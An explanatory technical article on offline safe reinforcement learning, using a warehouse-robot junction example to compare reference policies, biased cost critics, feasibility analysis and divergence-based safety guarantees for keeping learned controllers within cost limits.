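# Offline safe reinforcement learning constrained to a safe reference policy

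## Learning a safe policy from recorded data

Offline safe reinforcement learning methods train a program from recorded data alone to earn as much reward as possible while keeping harm below a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually over a very large number of attempts. Its errors are harmless in a game but can injure people in medicine or on a public road. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use medical treatment as one of their examples. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained program treat a patient and would not allow a partly trained one to do so, but a program can learn from the existing treatment histories of past patients.

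Recorded data shows only the outcomes of actions that were taken. To improve on the recorded behavior, a controller must sometimes act differently, and its estimates of the outcomes then rest on less evidence. Many methods therefore keep the new controller close to an existing one, the reference policy, which its users already have reason to think safe.

### States, policies and values

Take a warehouse robot that arrives at a junction. Its *state* is whatever the controller can observe that bears on the decision, such as position, speed and nearby traffic. It has four *actions*: it can wait, cross slowly, cross fast, or cut through a marked zone that robots should keep out of. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, a number for useful work, and a *cost*, a number for harm. The reference policy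 in this example looks like this:

| Action | Probability under the reference policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.09 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Cut through the zone | 0.01 | 4 | 1 |

Weighting each reward by its probability gives the reference policy a mean reward of 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.62. Its mean cost is 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.019, which is well within the warehouse's limit of 0.05.

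The junction example involves a single decision. Real tasks run over many steps, so the relevant quantities are the total reward and total cost over the whole sequence of states and actions, called the *trajectory*. Researchers usually multiply the reward or cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent as much as a collision now. A policy π has expected discounted reward R(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] and expected discounted cost C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t].

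Learning algorithms use three related quantities to measure how good a situation is. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines them in the same way for reward and for cost. The *value* V^π(s) is the expected discounted total of reward or cost from state s onward under policy π. The *action-value* Q^π(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and π chooses every later action. The *advantage* is the difference, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). A subscript r or c marks the reward or cost version.

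At the junction, the reference policy's reward value is 0.62, so crossing fast has a reward advantage of 2 − 0.62 = 1.38 and waiting has one of −0.62. The policy's cost value is 0.019, so crossing fast has a cost advantage of 0.081 and cutting through has one of 0.981. The word "advantage" is misleading for cost, because a positive value means the action is more harmful than the policy's average.

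Nobody can read Q off the data directly. A *critic* is a neural network that estimates it, and its training exploits the fact that the total from now on equals the immediate reward plus the discounted total from the next state:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q^π(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π picks there. Training nudges the network's output on the left towards the value on the right. That value contains another output of the same network (or of a slightly older copy), a practice known as *bootstrapping*, and it matters a good deal for what goes wrong later. Safe reinforcement learning trains two critics, one for reward and one for cost.

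### The constrained problem and its offline form

The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It consists of the states and actions, the transition probabilities between states, the reward and cost functions, the starting distribution and the discount factor. The task is to find a policy π that maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l, where l is the cost limit.

If the robot could choose any policy and knew every number in the table, its best choice would be to cross slowly half the time and fast half the time. This policy earns 1.5 and has a cost of 0.05, exactly the limit. Always cutting through the zone would earn 4, but its cost would be twenty times the limit.

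A common way to solve such problems is the *Lagrangian* form, which maximises reward minus a multiplier λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit l. Training raises λ when the estimated cost is above l and lowers it when the cost is below. At the junction, the right value of λ is 10. Crossing fast is then worth 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as crossing slowly, and cutting through is worth −6. If λ were 5, the robot would always cross fast and break the limit. If λ were 20, it would always cross slowly and earn less reward than the limit allows.

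The offline version adds a further constraint. The data come from a *behaviour policy* π_β, often unknown, which may be a mixture of several human operators and older controllers. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, give the form that earlier methods usually solve:

maximise E[V_r^π(s)] subject to E[V_c^π(s)] ≤ l and D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε.

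Here D measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ, often using the KL divergence, and ε is the largest difference the designer permits. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) presents this formulation as the obvious first attempt, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) still uses it to describe the methods that limit expected cost.

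The distance constraint is meant to keep the policy where the critics have data. It does not measure harm, so it helps keep the policy safe only if the policy it measures distance from is itself safe. Xu and colleagues point out that there may be no policy that satisfies both the distance constraint and the safety constraint. If the recorded robots had cut through the zone in a fifth of their passes, every policy very close to theirs would break the 0.05 limit. Deleting the unsafe records removes the conflict but also loses some of the best rewards.

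A tight distance limit can also exclude a policy that meets the cost limit when the reference is safe. The half-slow, half-fast policy meets the cost limit, but a small ε rules it out because it differs too much from the reference. It never waits, whereas the reference waits half the time, and it crosses fast more than five times as often as the reference does.

### Errors on actions missing from the data

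*Distribution shift* is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those that occur under the learned policy. Levine and colleagues distinguish shift in states from shift in actions because the two cause problems at different times.

The shift in states appears once the policy is running. A small mistake takes the robot somewhere the records do not cover, its next choice there is worse, and it drifts further off. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from earlier work on imitation. Even if every recorded state is labelled with the correct action, which is far more than offline reinforcement learning normally has, the best available bound on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. If the learner can instead collect fresh labels along its own path, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps. With an error rate of 1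 per cent and 100 steps, and leaving out a constant, the bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, without fresh labels and about one mistake with them. These are worst cases, and the robot will make far fewer mistakes in a task where it can easily recover.

The shift in actions does its harm during training. The critic evaluates only recorded states at that stage, but the value on the right of the training equation depends on the action a′ that the *new* policy would take, and the records may contain no example of that action. A neural network returns a number for any input, so it will estimate the value of reversing at full speed down the aisle even if no recorded robot ever did so and no data supports the estimate.

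Such errors do not average out as random errors might, because the policy is trained to favour actions with high estimated values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens in Q-learning, a method whose training target uses the highest-valued next action. Maximisation selects whichever action the critic overrates, and bootstrapping then copies the inflated value into the estimates for earlier states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program soon corrects the estimate because it tries the overrated action and gets a poor result, but an offline program cannot try the action, so the error remains.

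Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the effect. In it, soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, was trained from fixed data on a simulated running robot. The policy's actual return rose and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests ordinary overfitting to a small sample was not the cause.

Keeping π close to π_β directly counters this problem because, if the new policy picks only actions that appear reasonably often in the records, the critic only has to estimate the values of actions for which it has evidence. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that the behaviour policy and every policy near it may be much worse than the best policy the data could support.

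### Why errors about cost do more harm

Cost critics have the same problem with the sign reversed. A policy under a cost constraint moves towards actions with low estimated cost, so it favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Zero-mean noise is enough to cause this. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.1, and the critic independently estimates each at 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.05, half the true cost. Bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states.

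Gao and colleagues measured the bias in two established safe-learning algorithms by comparing each cost critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics consistently and significantly underestimated cost across several environments. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction in a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic. Both teams took their measurements during training with live interaction, where new data can correct some of the error. Offline training collects no new data, so I would be surprised if the bias were smaller there, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) raises the same concern for offline datasets.

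Wu and colleagues also explain why errors in reward and cost estimates have different consequences. A reward critic can be very inaccurate and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. A cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so an error that puts it on the wrong side of that limit moves the multiplier λ in the wrong direction.

The junction example shows the difference, and also that the claim about ranking is slightly overstated. Suppose the reward critic estimates the reward for cutting through as 12 instead of 4. The order of the four actions stays the same, but the best policy under these estimates changes to crossing slowly 95 per cent of the time and cutting through 5 per cent of the time. The robot's true reward drops from 1.5 to 1.15, while its true cost is still 0.05, which is within the limit.

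If the rewards are correct but the cost critic estimates the cost of crossing fast at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the order of the actions by cost stays the same. Always crossing fast then appears to meet the limit exactly, but its true cost is twice the limit. If the critic estimates the cost of cutting through at 0.04 instead of 1, the policy that appears best is to cut through every time, at a true cost of twenty times the limit. Cutting through is also the action with the least evidence, since 200 recorded passes under the reference policy would contain about two examples of it.

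The usual remedy is to bias the cost critic toward overestimates. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and use their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so the estimated cost rises when the critics disagree. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the cost value with an asymmetric loss that discourages underestimates. Xu and colleagues raise the estimated cost of actions outside the data above the limit. These methods all shrink the set of policies that appear acceptable, and they exclude some safe ones.

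### Two meanings of "safe"

So far, a policy has counted as safe if its *expected* cost is within the limit. Xu and colleagues call this a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard constraint, which permits no violation at any step of the trajectory.

The difference between the two is large. A limit of 0.05, with a cost of 1 for each trip through the marked zone, allows an average of one such trip in every twenty passes. The reference policy is well inside the limit, yet over 1,000 passes it still cuts through the zone about ten times and crosses fast about ninety times. An average is a sensible standard for tyre wear, but Zheng and colleagues argue that it is unacceptable in safety-critical industrial work, where a single violation may itself be an accident.

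One could try to get the hard constraint by setting l to zero. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) formulates its problem this way. Since costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means violations have probability zero. Zheng and colleagues argue that the ordinary cost value is difficult to use for this in practice. It can never fall below zero, so a safe state is right at the threshold, and a critic with any approximation error will rarely output exactly zero.

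They turn instead to *reachability analysis*, a technique from control theory. It starts from a function h(s) that is positive when state s violates the safety constraint and zero or negative when it does not. For a given policy, V_h^π(s) is the largest value of h anywhere along the trajectory that starts in s. Taking the best policy for avoiding harm gives

V_h(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t), with s_0 = s.

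V_h(s) is the worst future violation from s under the policy that minimizes it. If V_h(s) ≤ 0, at least one policy can avoid every future violation from s, and the state is *feasible*. If V_h(s) > 0, every policy will eventually violate the constraint. The *feasible region* is the set of all feasible states. When the data record only costs, Keswani and colleagues follow Zheng and colleagues in setting h to −1 where the cost is zero and to 25 where it is positive, which leaves a clear margin on either side of the threshold. Their *hazard critic* is a network that estimates the action-value version of V_h from data.

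A state can be safe now and still lie outside the feasible region. If the robot is heading for the marked zone with one metre of floor left and a braking distance of a metre and a half, it has violated nothing yet, but no action can keep it out. Wang and Zhang construct the region by starting with all the states that are safe now and repeatedly removing each state from which no action is certain to lead to another state in the set. Each round extends the check one step further ahead. Under mild mathematical conditions, the states that remain after every round are exactly those from which some policy can stay safe indefinitely.

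When outcomes are partly random, the same policy can produce a harmless trajectory in one run and a collision in another. Wang and Zhang therefore define V_h as the *probability* of ever violating the constraint, again under the policy that makes it smallest, and count a state as viable only if that probability is zero.

A state is feasible if at least one safe policy exists there. The junction is feasible, assuming that a waiting robot can keep waiting, but the reference policy incurs some cost in one pass out of ten, so it meets the soft standard and fails the hard one. Under the hard standard, the robot's best option is to cross slowly every time, for a reward of 1 instead of the 1.5 that the cost limit would have allowed.

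The hard constraint has no solution in infeasible states, so the policy needs another objective there. Zheng and colleagues have the policy maximise reward in feasible states, subject to staying safe, and ignore reward in infeasible states to minimise future violation. The limit on the policy's distance from π_β applies in both cases, because V_h is estimated from the same records as the other critics and is just as unreliable for actions missing from those records.

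## Which policy can serve as the safe reference

A policy constrained to stay close to a reference policy can inherit its faults, so users need reason to believe the reference is safe. Five kinds of policy can serve as the reference: the behaviour policy that generated the data, a clone trained only on that policy's safe trajectories, an existing controller that engineers can still query, a policy first trained to minimise cost, and the previous version of the policy being trained. The theory behind WSAC, a safe offline algorithm, assumes that the reference meets the cost limit, but the user must find such a policy.

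### The policy that produced the data

The behaviour policy is the usual choice because the critics have the most training data near it. It is safe if the people and machines in the records behaved safely. Anyone can check this without a critic by comparing the average total cost of the recorded trajectories with the limit, provided the costs were recorded accurately. Many datasets fail this check, and researchers often want some violations in the data so that the cost critic can learn from examples of harm.

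Xu and colleagues describe a conflict between the distance constraint and the cost limit. It arises when the data mix safe and unsafe behaviour, because a policy close to the mixture also copies its unsafe actions.

Suppose half of the warehouse records come from the cautious policy in the earlier table and half from a hurried one that crosses slowly in 20 per cent of passes, crosses fast in 60 per cent and cuts through the marked zone in 20 per cent. The mixture has a mean cost of 0.14, almost three times the limit of 0.05. A common measure of distance is the KL divergence, D_KL(π‖π_β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_β(a)), measured in nats. The closest policy that meets the limit is 0.066 nats from the mixture. If the designer sets ε below that, no policy satisfies both constraints. A larger ε allows both to be met, but the learner then uses much of its permitted distance to move away from the unsafe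 behaviour in the records.

Xu and colleagues tested the argument on three simulated walking robots, with motor torque as the cost. Each dataset held two million samples, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one that earned more reward. One of the methods they compared, BEAR-Lagrangian, has one multiplier for the cost constraint and another for the distance constraint. Training alternated between the two constraints, raising each multiplier in turn, and together the multipliers outweighed the reward. Their own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning, drops the distance constraint. It trains the cost critic to estimate costs above the limit for unfamiliar actions, and its reward critic counts the value of a next action as zero if that action's estimated cost is above the limit. The method earned more reward than the two constrained baselines and stayed within the cost limit. Three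 tasks with an artificial half-and-half mixture are a narrow test, but the multipliers behaved as the argument predicts.

A mixed behaviour policy can still be a useful reference for reward. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, start from trajectories that all earn high reward at varying cost, with no reward or cost recorded at any step. They prove that a policy close enough to the one that generated these data cannot earn much less reward. For safety, they use a small second set of trajectories known to be bad, such as drives through red lights. A cost model learns to assign bad trajectories a higher total cost than ordinary ones, and the policy then imitates the ordinary data while keeping this learned cost below a limit. If the data are worse than believed, the policy loses reward. Its safety depends on how well the bad examples cover the ways of causing harm.

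### A clone of the safe trajectories

An obvious remedy for mixed data is to delete the trajectories that exceed the cost limit and train a policy to imitate the rest. Training a policy by imitation is called *behaviour cloning*, and the filtered version is usually called BC-Safe. The reason to trust it is that every trajectory it imitates was within the limit, according to the cost labels.

The filter loses reward because a trajectory can exceed the limit in a few steps and be harmless and productive in all the others, as Xu and colleagues object. In the mixed warehouse data, the best policy within the limit crosses fast half the time, but 87 per cent of the fast crossings come from the hurried policy. Deleting the hurried policy's records therefore removes most of the evidence for the best policy. Xu and colleagues would rather "stitch" together good transitions from safe and unsafe trajectories.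 They also point out that a clone suits only the cost limit used to filter its training data, so changing the limit requires filtering the data and training again.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares policies cloned from several subsets of the same data. The policy cloned from the safe trajectories was safe on every task, but it earned less reward than the paper's full method, which learns from all the data. Policies cloned from trajectories close to the cost limit were unsafe on at least one task.

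Filtering out single transitions instead of whole trajectories could save some of the lost reward. Keswani and colleagues drop a transition from the policy's training when the recorded action looks hazardous in a state that looks feasible, and keep the rest of the trajectory. Their filter depends on the hazard critic being right about individual actions, whereas a filter on whole trajectories needs only the recorded totals.

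Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, found that policies cloned from whole safe trajectories met the limit on twelve of fifteen tasks, while policies cloned from short segments that were safe in themselves met it on two. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a series of coordinated actions, which selecting segments breaks up. A segment's own cost also leaves out what happened next. The hazard critic in Keswani and colleagues' filter tries to estimate that, so the result may not carry over to their method.

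A policy cloned only from safe trajectories can still be unsafe. Haroon and Fleming found that policies cloned from trajectories within the cost limit exceeded it on three of twenty tasks. On one of them, a simulated swimming robot, the mean cost was 36.8 against a limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming name two causes. The filter keeps trajectories just under the limit as well as those with no cost, so the clone may start with almost no margin. The clone also makes its own mistakes, which can build up over a long task.

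Haroon and Fleming's main proposal is for cases where nobody has recorded costs step by step. It replaces those records with two simpler kinds of judgement:

1. A labeller looks at pairs of short clips and picks the safer one. A network learns from these choices to score states, and each trajectory receives the average score of its states.
2. The labeller then checks 200 randomly chosen trajectories and reports whether each exceeded the limit.
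3. A statistical test uses these answers to examine possible cut-off scores, from the strictest to more lenient ones. It stops at the first cut-off that fails and certifies the last one that passed.

The procedure has at most a probability δ of certifying a selection in which more than a fraction α of the trajectories are unsafe. With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, it certified selections on four of the fifteen tasks. On the other eleven, it returned a cautious selection without a certificate. The benchmark's cost function provided the labels in these experiments, so the method has not yet been tested with human labelling errors.

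The certificate covers the training data and does not bound the policy's cost. On the swimming robot, the procedure selected a set of trajectories of which 14.5 per cent were unsafe, well below α, but the cloned policy's mean cost was still 58.9, almost three times the limit.

### A controller that engineers can query

Factories, vehicles and traffic systems often already have a working controller that can serve as the reference. Engineers can compute its action in any state, including states missing from the records, so they avoid the errors of cloning a policy from data. Mathematical analysis or years of operation may give them reason to trust the controller, but only under the conditions analyzed or encountered. A heavier load or a stricter limit can make it unsafe.

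*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the controller may break the cost limit. If the policy must stay within a fixed distance of the controller, an unsafe controller brings back the conflict found with mixed data, and a safe but inefficient one can rule out better policies. The paper's method, SPACE, therefore changes the distance during training. Each round improves the reward slightly, moves the policy back within the current distance of the controller, and then moves it to the nearest policy estimated to meet the cost limit. The distance starts small and grows whenever the measured cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous round.

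On five control tasks, including one with a human driving demonstration, SPACE averaged 40 per cent more reward than earlier methods, with a tenth of the violations. It measures cost by running each new version of the policy, which an offline learner cannot do. As the distance from the controller grows, the controller still provides useful behaviour, but safety increasingly depends on the cost estimate in the last step of the round.

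### Safe-Support Q-learning

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, make a much stronger assumption, that the reference policy's trajectories never leave a set of safe states. The reference policy can perform poorly as long as it is random enough to try many different safe actions. They build it from a hand-designed rule or controller, or by cloning a dataset of only safe transitions. The method has no cost critic and no cost limit, so all of its safety comes from the reference π_b.

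Because the data contain no unsafe actions, nothing in them tells the reward critic that such actions are bad. Lim and colleagues compensate by changing the value towards which they train the critic:

y = r + γ max over π of { Σ π(a|s′) Q(s′, a) − λ D_KL(π‖π_b) }.

In this formula λ sets the price of moving away from the reference. It is a different quantity from the multiplier on cost. The maximum has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to one, gives

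π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Substituting this policy back reduces the target to y = r + γλ ln Σ π_b(a|s′) exp(Q(s′, a)/λ). Lim and colleagues prove that repeated updates with this target lead to a unique Q when there are finitely many states and actions. A large λ leaves the policy almost equal to the reference, and a small λ lets it choose the action with the highest estimated value.

If π_b gives an action zero probability, the learned policy does too, however high the action's estimated value. A small probability gives much weaker protection because the exponential can multiply it many times over. Lim and colleagues need every probability to be positive for the KL term to be well defined, so they mix in a small share η of uniformly random choice. This gives even forbidden actions a little probability.

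The table applies the formula to the junction, using λ = 1 and each action's reward as its value. The first reference is the original. The second never cuts through the zone and waits slightly more often instead, and the third adds smoothing with η = 0.01.

| Reference policy | Cuts through under the reference | Cuts through under the new policy | Mean cost of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 19.5% | 0.219 |
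| Never cuts through | 0% | 0% | 0.029 |
| Never cuts through, smoothed | 0.25% | 5.7% | 0.085 |

The original reference stays well within the cost limit, but the new policy's cost is more than four times the limit. A reference that is safe on average is therefore not enough for this method. Smoothing alone also raises the cost above 0.05. Lim and colleagues reply that smoothing does not affect safety because the unsmoothed policy collects the data. This is true of data collection, but their formula for the final policy uses the smoothed version.

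The harm from smoothing depends on the value the critic gives the untried action. If the estimate stays at zero, the new policy cuts through about once in 900 passes. In a small problem with a separate table entry for every action, an untried action keeps its starting value, but a neural network may give it a high value.

Lim and colleagues tested the new method on two small standard problems. In FrozenLake, a character must cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes. The method learned better policies than the reference, and it learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning did from the same data. In CartPole, a moving cart balances a pole, and a tilt of more than nine degrees counted as unsafe. With only two actions, left and right, the method reached optimal performance, while most baselines failed or became unstable. With a continuous range of forces, it did well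 when the reference came from a hand-designed controller, but it performed poorly and its value estimates were unreliable when the reference was a policy cloned from recorded data.

At equal returns, the new method generally tilted the pole less than the baselines. Those baselines were general offline methods with no safety constraint, so the experiments do not show how the new method compares with other safe methods.

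The paper acknowledges that a cloned reference does not strictly guarantee safety, since a policy fitted to the data may still reach states outside the safe dataset. Its method therefore never runs the clone and uses it only to restrain the new policy during training. This avoids harm while the policy is learning, but the learned policy can still inherit the clone's mistakes.

### References made by training

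A designer who has no safe controller can train a policy to minimise cost and use that as the reference. LexiSafe, another offline method, also puts low cost ahead of reward. Such a policy is considered safe because of its training objective, but offline, the only evidence that training met that objective is the cost critic's estimate. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of some actions, training can produce a dangerous reference with a low estimated cost. Even with a correct critic, the reference can be useless. For example, a robot that waits at a junction forever has zero cost, but every policy close to it earns almost no reward.

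The previous version of the policy is also a convenient reference because the learner knows its action probabilities exactly. In the first step of each round, SPACE improves reward while staying within a small KL distance of the last policy. If the last version was safe and the change is small, the new version should be nearly as safe, and running it confirms this before the next change. Without such checks, each version is assumed safe because the one before it was, and the first version may never have been safe. Xu and colleagues rule out constrained policy optimisation, a well-known method of this type, for offline use because it needs fresh data from the current policy.

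Small updates also add up. If every update raises the robot's odds of cutting through the zone by 10 per cent, then after fifty updates the share of passes in which it does so rises from 1 per cent to 54 per cent, although no single update moves the policy by much more than 0.001 nats. An offline method therefore needs another constraint that keeps the policy close to the data or to some other fixed policy.

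### Data with almost no violations

Careful operation produces data with very few accidents, so the behaviour policy looks like an ideal reference. However, a cost critic trained only on zero costs learns to predict zero everywhere. Such data also provides no signal for training a policy to minimise cost, since every action appears equally harmless.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that such data can also hide infeasible states. If an operator stops a robot just before each collision, the last recorded state is infeasible, like that of the robot too close to the marked zone to brake, but the recorded costs don't distinguish it from a harmless state.

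Their method, PROCO, gets the missing information from a written description of the constraint. A large language model, instructed to be stricter than the text, turns the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The program must catch every example in a set of at most 100 unsafe transitions. The share of safe data it flags must also fall within a chosen range, which prevents it from labeling everything unsafe. If the program fails either test, the language model receives the results and tries again. When the permitted attempts run out, PROCO uses the best candidate.

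PROCO then learns from the records to predict the next state from the current state and action. It simulates short continuations from recorded states, with some random variation in the actions, and keeps those that end in a predicted violation. The hazard critic trains on these simulated continuations together with the relabelled records. For the simulated ones, it uses the most hazardous prediction from several models. The reward critic and the policy train on the recorded data alone, which limits the damage from simulation errors.

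The strict labels help because prediction errors accumulate with every simulated step. If the program also marks states near an obstacle as unsafe, a robot that cannot stop reaches a marked state in fewer steps, when the predictions are still fairly accurate.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks. They removed all unsafe samples from the training data but kept 100 per task to check the labelling program. They added PROCO to the feasibility-guided diffusion method of Zheng and colleagues, the latent-space method of Koirala and colleagues, and CAPS, a third safe offline method. The table gives costs as multiples of the limit and rewards normalised to the range in the original data.

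| Method | Tasks within the limit: alone → with PROCO | Mean cost: alone → with PROCO | Mean reward: alone → with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| Koirala and colleagues | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |

The reported improvements of "over 400%" match the drop in cost as a percentage of the limit, so CAPS's fall from 4.96 to 0.69 times the limit appears as 427 per cent. The mean cost fell to between a fifth and an eighteenth of its former value. Much of the reward was lost too, although the higher rewards had come from policies that mostly broke the limit.

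Plain cloning of the same violation-free data met the limit on none of the 17 tasks, and its mean cost was 4.4 times the limit, far worse than the BC-Safe results above. The limit was tighter here, and the difference in filtering probably also contributed. BC-Safe discards entire unsafe trajectories, whereas this dataset deliberately kept states that lead to violations, so the clone could learn to approach a violation even though the data contained none.

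PROCO still depends on how well the constraint is written and translated into a program. Safety was poor when Xue and colleagues left out the checks against recorded data, and it also fell when they used DeepSeek R1 in place of OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also restored the deleted violations in stages and compared PROCO with the diffusion method alone. PROCO was clearly safer while violations were scarce. Once all of them were restored, it still had lower cost, but in exchange for lower reward.

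## What closeness to a safe policy guarantees

Suppose a reference policy π₀ has an expected cost within the limit. Whether a policy close to π₀ is also within the limit depends on the measure of closeness and the number of decisions. Some measures give useful guarantees for a single decision, but over long sequences the usual guarantee is too weak to certify most policies worth training.

### Measures of closeness

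The common measures compare the probabilities π(a) and π₀(a) that the new policy and the reference give to each action in the same state:

- Total variation, ½ Σ |π(a) − π₀(a)|, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other.
- The KL divergence D_KL(π‖π₀) averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π(a)/π₀(a) over the actions of the new policy.
- The KL divergence in the other order, D_KL(π₀‖π), averages the logarithm of the inverted ratio over the actions of the reference.
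- The chi-squared divergence, χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))²/π₀(a), squares each difference and divides it by the reference's probability.
- A ratio cap β requires π(a) ≤ βπ₀(a) for every action.
- A shared-support constraint forbids only the actions to which π₀ gives zero probability.

The table applies these measures to four changes in the warehouse robot's policy at the junction. The first three each move 0.05 of probability away from waiting. The third moves it to reversing down the aisle, an action the reference policy never takes and whose cost is unknown. The fourth is the half-slow, half-fast policy that earns the most reward within the limit of 0.05.

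| New policy | Total variation | D_KL(π‖π₀) | D_KL(π₀‖π) | χ² | Largest ratio | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses slowly more often | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 0.019 |
| Cuts through more often | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.255 | 6 | 0.069 |
| Sometimes reverses | 0.05 | infinite | 0.053 | infinite | infinite | unknown |
| Half slow, half fast | 0.51 | 0.97 | infinite | 2.40 | 5.6 | 0.050 |

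Total variation is the same for the first three changes, although one is harmless and another breaks the limit. D_KL(π‖π₀) heavily penalizes actions that are rare under the reference and rules out new ones, but it allows the policy to drop actions that the reference takes. D_KL(π₀‖π) does the reverse. It is only 0.053 nats for a completely new action, but it rules out the half-slow, half-fast policy because that policy never waits.

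The order of the KL divergence also matters when the policy is limited to a simple distribution. Suppose half of the recorded robots steered left around a pillar and half steered right, and the new policy must choose its steering angle from a single bell curve. Minimising D_KL(π₀‖π) stretches the curve over both routes, centred on the pillar, whereas minimising D_KL(π‖π₀) tends to fit the curve to one route. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; published at NeurIPS as *Don't Trade Off Safety*) uses D_KL(π‖π₀) for this reason, although it is harder to optimise.

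A shared-support constraint is the weakest of the six when the reference policy sometimes acts dangerously. It would let the robot cut through the marked zone on every pass, because the reference occasionally does so. A ratio cap is much stronger. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that such a cap also bounds the KL divergence and other divergences in the same family. A cap of β limits D_KL(π‖π₀) to ln β and χ² to β − 1. A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio, since the second policy in the table is only 0.06 nats from the reference but cuts through the zone six times as often.

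### What each measure guarantees for one decision

A ratio cap gives the simplest guarantee. Costs are never negative, so if the new policy makes no action more than β times as likely as the reference does, its mean cost is at most β times the reference's. The reference's mean cost is 0.019 and the limit is 0.05, so a cap of 2.6 keeps the new policy's mean cost at or below 0.0494. The guarantee requires knowing only the reference's mean cost, not which actions are harmful or how harmful they are.

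The cap still leaves room for improvement. The best policy it allows cuts through in 2.6 per cent of passes, crosses fast in 23.4 per cent and crosses slowly in the rest. That policy earns 1.31, more than double the reference's 0.62, and its cost is exactly 0.0494.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a rule that produces the same policy. A quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated reward, keeps the top-ranked ones until they account for a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference, so the two policies match when q = 1/2.6, or about 38 per cent. If the reward estimates are badly wrong, the quantilizer gets less reward, but the bound on its cost still holds.

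The KL divergence from the reference policy limits how much the mean cost can rise. If the cost of a single decision is at most c_max, moving a share of probability raises the mean cost by at most c_max times that share. The total variation is the share moved, and *Pinsker's inequality* bounds it by √(D_KL/2). With c_max = 1, the robot's mean cost may rise by at most 0.031, so this argument guarantees safety only if the KL divergence is below 2 × 0.031², or about 0.0019 nats. The quantilizer's policy is safe even though its KL divergence from the reference is 0.70 nats, more than 350 times that threshold.

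Most of this gap arises because the KL argument uses the largest possible cost and ignores how rarely the reference incurs it. When the cost of every action is known, the nearest policy that breaks the limit can be calculated to be 0.027 nats away, fourteen times the distance that Pinsker's inequality certifies. A bound based on the chi-squared divergence also uses the spread of the reference's costs. It limits the rise in mean cost to σ_c √χ², where σ_c is the standard deviation of cost under the reference, here 0.103. For the policy that cuts through more often, the bound is 0.052 and the true rise is 0.050.

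Users usually know how much harm they can accept, but they have no easy way to translate it into nats or into a value of β. Prinster and colleagues find the cap from the safe policy's own records. Their method rests on an identity: the mean loss of a new policy equals the mean loss over the safe policy's records after weighting each record by π(a)/π₀(a). It then works as follows:

1. The user states the largest acceptable risk α.
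2. The method starts with a small β, which keeps the policy almost identical to the safe one, and estimates the risk from the weighted records, with an upward adjustment for the limited sample.
3. It raises β for as long as every policy examined so far stays within α.
4. In use, it draws actions from one of the two policies and randomly rejects some of them, so that the actions it keeps respect the cap.

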